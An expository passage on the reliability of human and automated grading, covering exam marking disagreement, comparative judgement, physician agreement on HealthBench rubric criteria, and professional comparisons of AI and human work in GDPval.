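The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Sherwood thinks the quality of marking is very high and that the problem is that grades don't account for marks being "fuzzy". If 41 and 42 are both legitimate marks for a script and the grade boundary is 42, an examiner who gives either mark has made no mistake, but the grade depends on who marked the script. The idea of legitimate marks is a good defence of examiners, but it doesn't help a candidate who loses a university place. It even rules out one remedy, because boards reviewing a script should not replace one legitimate mark with another.

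Sherwood would replace grades with a mark and a margin, such as 54 ± 4. Ofqual has considered something similar, but 84% of those who responded to a consultation around 2013 wanted to keep grades. Ofqual also expects that universities and employers would set their own cut-offs on any new scale.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. Answering an MP's question, Ofqual (2025) relied on its published research and gave no new probabilities. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviews of the summer 2025 exams found a marking error in 198,880 of 513,045 papers and other exam components, or 38.8%. This rate is a poor guide to exams in general, because schools mostly ask for a review when they suspect a mistake. The reviews also don't count legitimate differences between examiners' marks. In 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English*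 attributed the resits to which examiner had marked the pupils' papers. The same disagreements presumably also let some pupils pass whom a senior examiner would have failed.

### Why long answers are hard to mark

*A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, investigated why examiners disagree about some answers. The researchers recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language, and used scripts from 2016 whose marks schools had challenged. Each examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 that had already been marked. The groups then met to discuss 120 answers, chosen because their marks had varied.

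The researchers sorted the causes into four categories that Black and Paul Newton had proposed in 2016. An answer could fall into more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural error, such as using the wrong mark scheme | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error, such as misreading a word | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty about what the candidate meant | 51 | 35 |
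| Definitional uncertainty about what deserves credit | 15 | 48 |

Ofqual counts the two kinds of uncertainty as legitimate disagreement. In biology, examiners most often disagreed about what a candidate had meant. For example, some accepted "mindset" where the mark scheme gave "psychological effects". In English language, they mostly disagreed about how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. An essay might have good vocabulary and empathy but badly constructed sentences, a combination the mark scheme doesn't describe. A longer answer gives a candidate more chances to do well in one respect and badly in another.

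Whether a mark counted as an error or a legitimate difference depended partly on rank. The researchers counted a mark as a procedural error if the principal examiner and others in the meeting said it was outside the acceptable range. English examiners were often reluctant to admit giving a different mark from the principal examiner, so the meetings may have missed some sincere disagreement. But the researchers also classed some doubtful shortcuts as inferential uncertainty. Examiners guessed a candidate's sex or ability from the handwriting, and one said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." I don't think a mark based on such a guess is legitimate, even if the answer was ambiguous.

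Long answers also have a statistical disadvantage. Rhead and colleagues found in 2016 that the standard deviation of examiners' errors grows roughly in proportion to the marks available for a question. If the standard deviation is 10% of the maximum mark, it is 3 marks for a 30-mark essay and 0.3 marks for a 3-mark question. Ten 3-mark questions are also worth 30 marks, but independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is √(10 × 0.3²), or about 0.95 marks. The essay's is about three times as large, although examiners are equally precise relative to the marks available for each question.

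This is a reason to score a long report in parts. But the errors cancel fully only if the judgements are independent, and the halo effect or a grader's severity can push all of one grader's scores in the same direction. Dividing a script among several examiners prevents one examiner's bias from affecting every score. In simulations by Holmes and colleagues, this reduced the standard deviation of the total by about 10% on average, and by 15% in GCSE English language.

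*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study from Measurement Incorporated, describes work by Wolfe and colleagues in which length and lexical diversity (the variety of words in a text) explained 25% of the variance in how easy essays were to score. Graders were more accurate on shorter essays and on those with more varied vocabulary.

The 2022 study covered short answers, which 1,329 graders scored from 0 to 2. Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between graders for only 3%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The graders had all passed a qualifying test, which probably removed the worst. If the same holds for long texts, a programme would gain more from finding the difficult texts and having extra people read them than from replacing its weaker graders.

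### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, examiners read two scripts and choose the better one instead of giving marks. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one alone.

The usual model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each script a quality value, a for script A and b for script B, and predicts the examiners' choices:

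P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds equals a − b, so the scale is in logits, like the many-facet Rasch model's. If examiners prefer A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A is ln 3, or 1.1 logits, above B. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, A is 2.2 logits above C. The model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared them. With many scripts, software finds the values that make all the observed choices most probable.

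A grader's severity doesn't affect a comparison between two scripts, because an examiner who takes two marks off every script lowers both equally. Differences in taste still affect it. One of Diederich's mechanics readers would choose the essay with better spelling over the one with better ideas.

In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin compared the method with ordinary marking on three AS history questions, one from each of three exam boards. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners judged 60 answers plus six or seven anchor texts. Each examiner was asked to compare 60 random pairs. In a separate task, the same examiners ranked all the answers, using the anchor texts as reference points. They used a one-page diagram of what makes a good answer, which the principal examiners had drawn up for the study, instead of the mark scheme.

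The three methods gave similar results. The order from the comparisons correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the order from the average marks in a parallel marking exercise. To see which order was more valid, the researchers checked how well each predicted candidates' marks on the other paper in the qualification. All three methods had average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58.

The comparisons had a scale separation reliability of 0.87 or 0.88, which is the estimated share of the variance in the quality values that reflects real differences. Individual markers of the same questions had average correlations with one another of only 0.52 to 0.54. This gap doesn't show that comparing is far more reliable than marking, because the first figure describes the pooled opinion of a panel that compared each answer 23 to 27 times. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six ordinary markers would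 also have a reliability of about 0.87.

Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher tested this explanation in 2018 with 17 markers of GCSE English essays, in a study that Holmes and colleagues describe. They took pairs of essays from a real comparative judgement exercise and replaced each judge's choice with the essay that one of the markers had given the higher mark. These artificial choices predicted pupils' results on related tests at least as well as the real ones. They concluded that comparative judgement was a form of multiple marking with a simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics". The principal examiner's mark predicted those results better than two ordinary markers together did, but worse than the average of all 17. This supports using a senior examiner's mark as the standard when boards can afford only one mark per essay, and a large panel's average when they can afford more.

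Some systems also make the reliability figure too high by choosing the pairs adaptively. To save effort, they match scripts that seem similar in quality so far, because comparing a very good script with a very bad one gives little information. In a 2012 study of a geography essay, Chris Whitehouse and Alastair Pollitt used adaptive pairing and found very high reliability, but a correlation of only 0.63 with ordinary marks. Holmes and colleagues note that later work by Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello suggests adaptive pairing inflates the reliability statistic.

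If all the scripts were equally good and examiners chose between them by tossing a coin, some scripts would still win their first few contests, and an adaptive system would then pair them with other winners. Because the model gives more credit for beating a script with a strong record, the luckiest scripts would move further up the scale and the unluckiest further down. The reliability statistic can count part of this extra spread as real differences in quality. Holmes and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing scripts at random. For an adaptive system, a safer check is to have a second panel judge the same scripts and see whether it produces the same order.

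Studies disagree about whether comparing answers takes less time than double marking. Holmes and colleagues estimated that comparisons could match the predictive value of double marking in 12.5 minutes per answer instead of 30. But they had not timed the marking and assumed that it took about as long as putting the answers in order. The saving also requires cutting the number of comparisons to about 155 per question, and the model began to fail below about 150. In Benton and Gallacher's study, comparisons predicted results about as well as double marking but took 23.5 minutes per essay instead of 14.

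In exams, the method would also leave candidates with no mark to challenge and little explanation of their place in the order. Boards would still have to divide the scale into grades, and a script close to a boundary could still fall on either side. These problems matter less when the aim is only to learn which of two sources produces better work, as in GDPval, a test in which professionals compare AI-written work with work by people.

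## Physicians marking AI health answers criterion by criterion: HealthBench

Comparing two scripts ranks them but does little to explain the ranking. Graders can instead break the judgement of a text into small yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions, uses this method. It has about 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message, and physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the replies.

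*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good reply contains and negative for an error or a safety risk. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 9 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital. A reply that recommends an ambulance but also offers driving as an alternative, and doesn't ask when the pain began, scores (9 − 8) / 14, or about 0.07.

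A language model normally marks the replies, and OpenAI originally used its own GPT-4.1. To check the model's verdicts, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against 34 "consensus" criteria that physicians had agreed were important and that recur across many conversations. It published these verdicts without naming the physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

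The physicians disagreed a lot for such a simple task. They had no scale to interpret and no strengths to weigh against weaknesses, and their profession had endorsed the criteria.

### Physicians and the automated grader

Developers usually report agreement on HealthBench as macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

F1 = 2 × cases both graders marked met / (2 × cases both marked met + cases they split on)

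Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". When two graders mark "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so graders who agree only by chance get 0.5.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical language models, scored each physician against the others who had marked the same case and got 0.672, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, got 0.698 on the same data. These models therefore match a physician about as often as another physician does. This is an easy standard to meet, because a grader who always gave the majority opinion of physicians would match any one physician more often than a randomly chosen colleague would.

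Two automated graders can match physicians equally well and still score the same model differently. *MeditronFO*'s grader scored one model 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria than OpenAI had.

### Dividing the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas used generalizability theory to find out where the physicians' disagreement comes from. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972, and it is one of the methods that Baird and colleagues applied to geography and psychology marks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that older test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory gives each source of error its own variance component. A component is the amount of variation in the scores that the source accounts for.

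Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted this model:

verdict = overall average + physician's effect + criterion's effect + residual

The physician's effect is how lenient or severe they are, and the criterion's effect is how easy it is to meet. The residual is the part of the verdict that the other terms don't predict. If a lenient physician marks an easy criterion, the model might predict 0.9, so a verdict of "not met" (0) would leave a residual of −0.9.

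| Component | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Judging by the square roots of the variance components, the rate of "met" marks typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points for a physician and about 17 for a criterion. Adjusting for how strictly each physician marks would therefore do little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

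Rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but physicians disagreed on nearly all of them at fairly similar rates.

### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as pattern noise (physicians' individual reactions to particular cases) plus occasion noise (physicians' inconsistency with themselves). That overstates the disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences between cases.

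Suppose two physicians check 100 replies for advice to call an ambulance. Half of the replies contain it, and the physicians agree on every one. The model's only inputs are the physician and the criterion, so it predicts 0.5 for every verdict. All of the variance goes into the residual, although the physicians never disagreed.

An intraclass correlation avoids this by estimating the variance between texts separately. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calculates one for human ratings of how well second-language speakers suit their wording to a situation. The variance is 0.871 for the text, 0.145 for the rater and 0.391 for the residual. The consistency ICC for one rater leaves out the rater variance, so it is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69.

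Borgohain and Mariathas don't publish such an analysis for HealthBench, but their totals are enough for a rough calculation. If physicians marked 77% of cases "met" without regard to the reply, two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. They actually split on 22.5%. (Counting pairs of physicians, which is fairer to the few cases with more than two graders, the figure is 22.0%.)

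kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) = 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

The pairwise figure gives a kappa of 0.38. For yes/no verdicts, the share of the variance that comes from disagreement equals observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement. This is 1 minus kappa, or a little over 60%. Severity accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that share. The 81.8% can then be divided approximately as follows.

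| Part of the variance | Approximate share |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians' severity | 2% |
| Differences between criteria | 16% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | 22% |
| Disagreement other than severity | 60% |

Disagreement is still the largest part. Severity makes up only about 4% of it, compared with 39% among Starch's instructors and about 11% in the seeded geography answers. A yes/no question may give a strict grader less room to be strict than a percentage scale does.

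The split between the second and third rows is less certain than the total for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried adding a term for how each physician reads each criterion. It absorbed about half of the variance attributed to the criterion and left the residual unchanged. If about 8% of the variance comes from physicians who consistently read a criterion more strictly or loosely than their colleagues, it should be counted as disagreement, and real differences between replies account for closer to 30%.

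The figure of 0.36 to 0.38 is also the one to compare with other studies. Borgohain and Mariathas instead use 2.4%, the share of variance due to the physicians. They call an intraclass correlation of 0.43, from clinicians who rated medical answers on a numerical scale, substantially higher, but that figure is the share of variance due to the answers. On the comparable figures, physicians agreed slightly less on the yes/no criteria than clinicians did on the scale, though the two studies used different texts.

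Nobody can say how much of the 60% is occasion noise, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual. They cite a study in which pathologists repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when they looked again at breast biopsies they had classed as atypical. Also, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, and in those cases a disagreement could mean either that one physician made a slip or that the profession is divided.

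### Borderline replies and missing context

Borgohain and Mariathas then tested what predicts a split. Few things did.

| Possible predictor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | Splits common for middling and weak replies, rare for replies that nearly everyone passed |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | Splits on 28.0% of cases, against 13.2% without uncertainty |
| Genuine medical uncertainty | Splits on 13.4% of cases, against 13.2% |
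| Medical specialty of the question | No two specialties reliably different |
| Evaluative wording in the criterion | Slightly more splits |
| Length of the criterion or the reply | No reliable effect |
| Meaning of the whole text, as a language model encodes it | No better than chance |

The effect of a reply's quality on disagreement is partly an artefact. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the reply's average rate of "met" verdicts, and physicians can't have disagreed about a reply that they all passed on every criterion. When each case was left out of the measure of its own reply's quality, the effect remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some effect is still to be expected, since examiners also disagree more about candidates near a grade boundary.

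Physicians disagreed more often when a case was missing context. In a separate group decision, physicians labeled 8,526 HealthBench cases by type of uncertainty. One label marks uncertainty that more information would remove, such as when a user doesn't mention their age or current medication. Another marks questions on which medicine has no settled answer. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with removable uncertainty as with none. For questions with no settled answer, they were 1.01 times as high, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.25.

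The physicians didn't disagree more when medicine itself was uncertain. Their task was to judge whether a reply met a criterion, and two physicians who both know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can easily agree on whether a reply said so. If the user has left out their age, though, each physician has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones.

The labels might also coincide with different criteria. The 8,526 cases have an overall split rate of 19.2%, the same as HealthBench's group of criteria on hedging, so they are probably the cases that test whether a reply expresses the right amount of doubt. The finding may not extend to other criteria, such as the accuracy of a dose. In a separate set of labels, physicians also split more often when the user had not given enough context (35.3% of cases) than when the user had (25.8%).

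Benchmark designers could fill in the missing details, but this would sometimes remove what is being tested. Physicians disagreed most often, on 30.0% of cases, over criteria about seeking context, and testing whether a reply asks for missing information requires leaving some out. For those cases, it would be better to tell graders which missing facts matter.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit when physicians marked questions in their own field, but this is the weakest of the null results. They didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they inferred them from the questions each physician had marked, which a language model had sorted by specialty. They accept that the test could have missed a benefit.

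All the predictors together leave most of the disagreement unexplained, but even a perfect measure of how contested each case is would poorly predict whether two physicians disagreed. If physicians were evenly divided over a reply, two chosen at random would still agree half the time.

### Whether smaller criteria bring more agreement

When graders read a criterion differently, the usual advice is to make it more specific. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review, recommends breaking broad concepts into specific items, defining each score level with examples, and training the graders. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria were already yes/no items, but they were general enough to be reused across conversations. Two later projects used criteria written or adapted for individual cases and measured how well physicians agreed on them.

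*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, gave each of 2,500 medical cases exactly 30 yes/no criteria. In a pilot, shorter lists had missed core content, and longer ones had spread the evaluation across minor details. Two separate groups of physicians each marked 11 models' replies to 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system, with about 13 criteria each. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

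These kappas are higher than HealthBench's 0.36 to 0.38 mostly because the base rates differ. Physicians marked about half of the criteria "met" in both newer studies, compared with 77% in HealthBench. Raw agreement is nearly the same in all three.

| Physicians compared with physicians | Criteria | Share marked "met" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 34 recurring | 77% | about 78% | 0.36 to 0.38 |
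| Hisada and colleagues | about 13 per case | about half | 76% | 0.51 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 per case | 51% and 54% | about 77% | about 0.54 |

The last two figures for Zheng and colleagues are conversions from macro-F1. If a grader is equally accurate whatever the true answer, as the University of York assumes, physicians who agree 78% of the time would have a kappa of 0.56 on a set split evenly between the two possible answers. The studies differ in language, cases and procedure, and Zheng's groups included checkers as well as annotators, but there is no sign that criteria tailored to the case produced more agreement than general criteria.

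Hisada's study also shows that physicians can accept a criterion and then disagree about how to apply it. The same reviewers who split on a quarter of the verdicts had approved 93.6% of the criteria without objection. Zheng and colleagues give a likely reason. Agreement was lowest on plausible replies that left things implicit, such as the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. If a criterion requires an emergency threshold and the reply advises seeing a doctor "if it gets much worse", two physicians can interpret the criterion the same way and still disagree about whether the reply meets it. Ofqual's researchers, who studied the marking of biology answers, called this inferential uncertainty, and more detailed mark schemes don't remove it.

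Small criteria might still help, because errors can cancel in the total. In Hisada's data, two physicians' total scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the physicians had disagreed independently on each of 13 equally weighted criteria at the observed rate, the average gap would have been about 0.11. Unequal points and negative criteria probably explain much of why the actual gap was larger. Several criteria can also depend on the same sentence of a reply, so one difference in interpretation changes several verdicts.

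### Specific items against general ratings

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, compared a case-specific rubric with a general one on the same consultations. They tested AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients by video, against primary care physicians and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Medical residents played the patients and scored each consultation straight afterwards. They scored items on the case-specific rubric from 0 to 2 and answered general questions, such as how empathic the doctor was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

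Two residents played each of ten scenarios. Shah and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to measure how similarly the residents ranked the physicians and the two AI systems. Tau-b is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It ranged from 0.545 to 0.915 across the case-specific categories and from −0.063 to 0.862 across the general questions.

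The general questions with high agreement were about things a grader can observe. Tau-b was 0.862 for how fully the doctor asked about family history, higher than for most of the case-specific categories. It was 0.144 for explaining information clearly and −0.063 for addressing the patient's concerns. So agreement may depend more on how easy the quality is to observe than on whether the item is specific to the case. The case-specific categories also add up several items, and sums are more reliable than the single ratings used for the general questions.

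These figures compare one person with another, but each resident scored a different conversation. A low tau-b may mean that the doctor or the AI system behaved differently in the second conversation, and a high one may mean that the physicians and the two AI systems differed so much that anyone would have ranked them the same way. On spotting warning signs, the physicians scored 87%, AI co-clinician 67% and GPT-Realtime 20%, and tau-b was 0.713. On triage, the physicians and AI co-clinician tied at 92%, and tau-b was the lowest of the case-specific categories. The residents also knew when they were talking to a human doctor.

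*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found very little agreement among clinicians who gave general ratings. Six senior diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers to patients' questions about glucose readings, half written by a chatbot and half by the clinicians themselves. Three clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing its source, and none rated their own answers.

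| Quality | ICC for a single clinician |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 |
| Clarity | 0.214 |
| Personalisation | 0.219 |
| Actionability | 0.324 |
| Empathy | 0.324 |
| Overall quality (mean of the six) | 0.272 |

Accuracy seems the most objective criterion, but its ICC was not near the top because most answers were fairly accurate, and the ICC falls when texts are alike. Part of the agreement on overall quality came from the clinicians' shared preference for the chatbot, whose answers they rated 0.78 points higher on average. The ICC was 0.154 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers. The study is therefore good evidence that these clinicians preferred the chatbot's answers, but it provides almost none about which individual answers were best.

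Averaging each clinician's ratings of the six qualities helped little, and the mean was less reliable than the empathy ratings alone. If a clinician's errors on the six had been independent, the mean should have been much more reliable than any single rating. Severity or the halo effect probably pushed each clinician's six ratings in the same direction.

The strongest agreement figures for small criteria come from comparing a model with people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a hierarchy of more than 100 yes/no checks for answers from a personal health assistant. Software selects the checks relevant to each question, and a language model applies them. Its scores had an ICC of 0.876 with those of a panel of one physician and five other health experts, and a kappa of 0.787 on individual criteria. An earlier automated judge working from broad principles had an ICC of 0.291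 and a kappa of 0.431. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports a kappa of 0.77 between its automated, guideline-based method and clinicians.

Neither result shows that smaller criteria make experts agree with one another, but Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that specific checks make an automated judge more useful. They replaced patients' real health data with plausible false values and compared each judge's scores before and after. RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of these tests, while the older judge did so in 49% to 58%.

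### What a checklist may leave out

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a dangerous mistake. One model answered questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks, and another inserted a single error into each answer, changing nothing else. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance. An automated grader then scored both versions with the same rubric, and the scores were often identical. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored almost the same as the safe version.

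The rubrics worked best when a criterion required the grader to check the fact in question. Farrow and colleagues also tested highly specific rubrics, generated by another model, on pairs of correct and false medical answers. If a tie counts as half a win, the correct answer won 79% of the hardest pairs with the full rubrics and 66% after they removed the criteria that checked facts. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

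Specific criteria help with errors their writers foresaw. A rubric for a question about headaches can hardly list every false statement a model might make about paracetamol. If an answer met every criterion but also made a dangerous false claim about the drug, graders using the rubric would probably agree that it met them all, so their measured agreement would be high even though the score ignored the error.

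A criterion can also be specific and wrong. Hisada and colleagues describe a Brazilian conversation about chest pain whose rubric, when simply translated into Japanese, required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 met a version that required Japan's number. More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, and another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice.

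Long checklists also tend to reward thoroughness. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases and had other physicians mark them. The answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Some were presumably incomplete, but a good doctor may also leave out points that a patient doesn't need. The benchmark weights all 30 criteria equally, so omitting a safety warning lowers the score no more than omitting a minor detail.

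Experts don't agree well on which errors are serious, which limits the value of having one read the whole answer to flag serious errors that the checklist misses. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, judge whether the errors in 117 of the altered answers would change the diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers per answer. The reviewers said yes 80% of the time, and paired reviewers agreed on 69% of the answers. Two people who each said yes to a random 80% would agree on 68%, so kappa is only about 0.03.

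Farrow and colleagues had more success with two automated remedies. Adding a criterion for each known type of error improved detection, but somebody has to anticipate each type. Checking an answer's claims against retrieved medical sources found some errors the rubrics had missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

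## Professionals comparing AI work products with human ones: GDPval

In GDPval, a 2025 test of how well AI models do tasks from ordinary professional jobs, OpenAI had graders compare two whole pieces of work and pick the better one. Graders using this method can take any flaw into account, including a serious error that a checklist might miss because nobody wrote a criterion for it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and journalists. They are the largely computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that answers it, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.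 The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI made 220 of them public, five for each occupation.

For the public tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choice in writing. Comparisons averaged over an hour, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

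The best of the seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human's or better.

Graders may sometimes have known which deliverable came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The comparison may also slightly favour the human expert, whose deliverable came with the task and who probably understood the request better than anyone.

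### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement between two graders = 1 − |first score − second score|

GDPval scores agreement between two graders as 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other states a preference. Agreement among the professionals was 70.8%, averaged over all pairs of graders for each deliverable and then over deliverables. Agreement between the professionals and an automated grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5 was 65.7%, excluding 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't handle reliably.

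The 70.8% therefore includes partial agreement as well as identical verdicts. If 60 of 100 pairs of graders gave the same verdict, 22 had one grader who called a tie and one who had a preference, and 18 had opposite preferences, agreement would be 60 + 11 = 71%, because each of the 22 counts as half.

Ties are treated differently in the 47.6%, where each one counts fully for the model. If a model and a human were equally good and graders called a tie in 10% of comparisons, each side would win 45%, and the model's win-or-tie rate would be 55%. With that many ties, a rate of 47.6% would mean that the model won 37.6% of comparisons and lost 52.4%, which is further from parity than 47.6% suggests.

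Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how much agreement chance would produce. They argue that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha were both designed to handle ordered scores. The only thing missing is the disagreement to expect from two graders who hand out verdicts at the usual rates without looking at the work:

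chance disagreement = 2 × wins × losses + ties × (1 − ties)

For a model that wins half of its comparisons, with no ties, chance disagreement is 0.50. Most of the models won less than half. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, o4-mini 29.1%, o3 35.2% and GPT-5 39.0%, so a pooled rate of about a third is more realistic, which makes chance disagreement 0.44. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement.

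| | Reported agreement | Kappa if models win half | Kappa if models win a third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two professionals | 70.8% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Professional and automated grader | 65.7% | 0.31 | 0.23 |

These figures are rough, since they ignore ties and assume that the automated grader prefers the models' work as often as people do. By these figures, the five-point gap between the two rows is between a quarter and a third of the agreement that professionals reach beyond chance. The automated grader also agreed less with people about OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because language models tend to favour their own output.

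Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a human's. That may be true, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on it. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work in a random 12.5% of comparisons would agree 78% of the time.

GDPval's kappa of 0.34 to 0.42 is close to the 0.36 to 0.38 for HealthBench physicians, who disagreed more often when a case was missing context. Missing context is a less likely explanation in GDPval, because graders had the reference files and rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Many of the comparisons were probably close. Two graders with identical standards will still disagree if the deliverables are almost equally good, just as an intraclass correlation falls when texts are alike.

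### One win rate from three different panels

Suppose three graders each compare a model's work with a human's on 100 tasks, without ties. In all three panels below, the model gets 144 of the 300 votes.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks where all three prefer the model | 48 | 0 | 26 |
| Tasks where two prefer the model | 0 | 44 | 22 |
| Tasks where one prefers the model | 0 | 56 | 22 |
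| Tasks where none prefers the model | 52 | 0 | 30 |
| Model's win rate | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Agreement between pairs of graders | 100% | 33% | 71% |
| Standard error of the win rate, in points | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

In panel A, the model is plainly better at 48 tasks and plainly worse at 52. An employer could work out what the 48 have in common and give the model that kind of work. In panel B, the graders split on every task, so no group of tasks clearly suits the model, and whether a client likes its work depends mostly on the client.

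A small margin of error around a win rate does not show that the graders agreed. The panel that disagrees most gives the most precise win rate, because the standard errors treat the 100 tasks as a sample of a larger body of work. When every task is a near-even split, another 100 tasks would give almost the same rate. When graders always agree, the rate depends heavily on which tasks were sampled, and a fourth person grading each task would add no information.

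Panel C has about the agreement that GDPval reports. With three graders and no ties, 71% agreement means they were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split two to one on the other 44%. Graders choosing at random would have been unanimous on 25%. So GDPval's graders recognised many clear wins and losses, but for nearly half of the deliverables the verdict depended on which grader gave it.

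Some of the clear cases seem related to task length and sector. Models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

### Correctness, format and style in one verdict

Because a single verdict combines everything a grader cares about, Patwardhan and colleagues used an automated pipeline to sort the graders' written justifications into categories. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was failure to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

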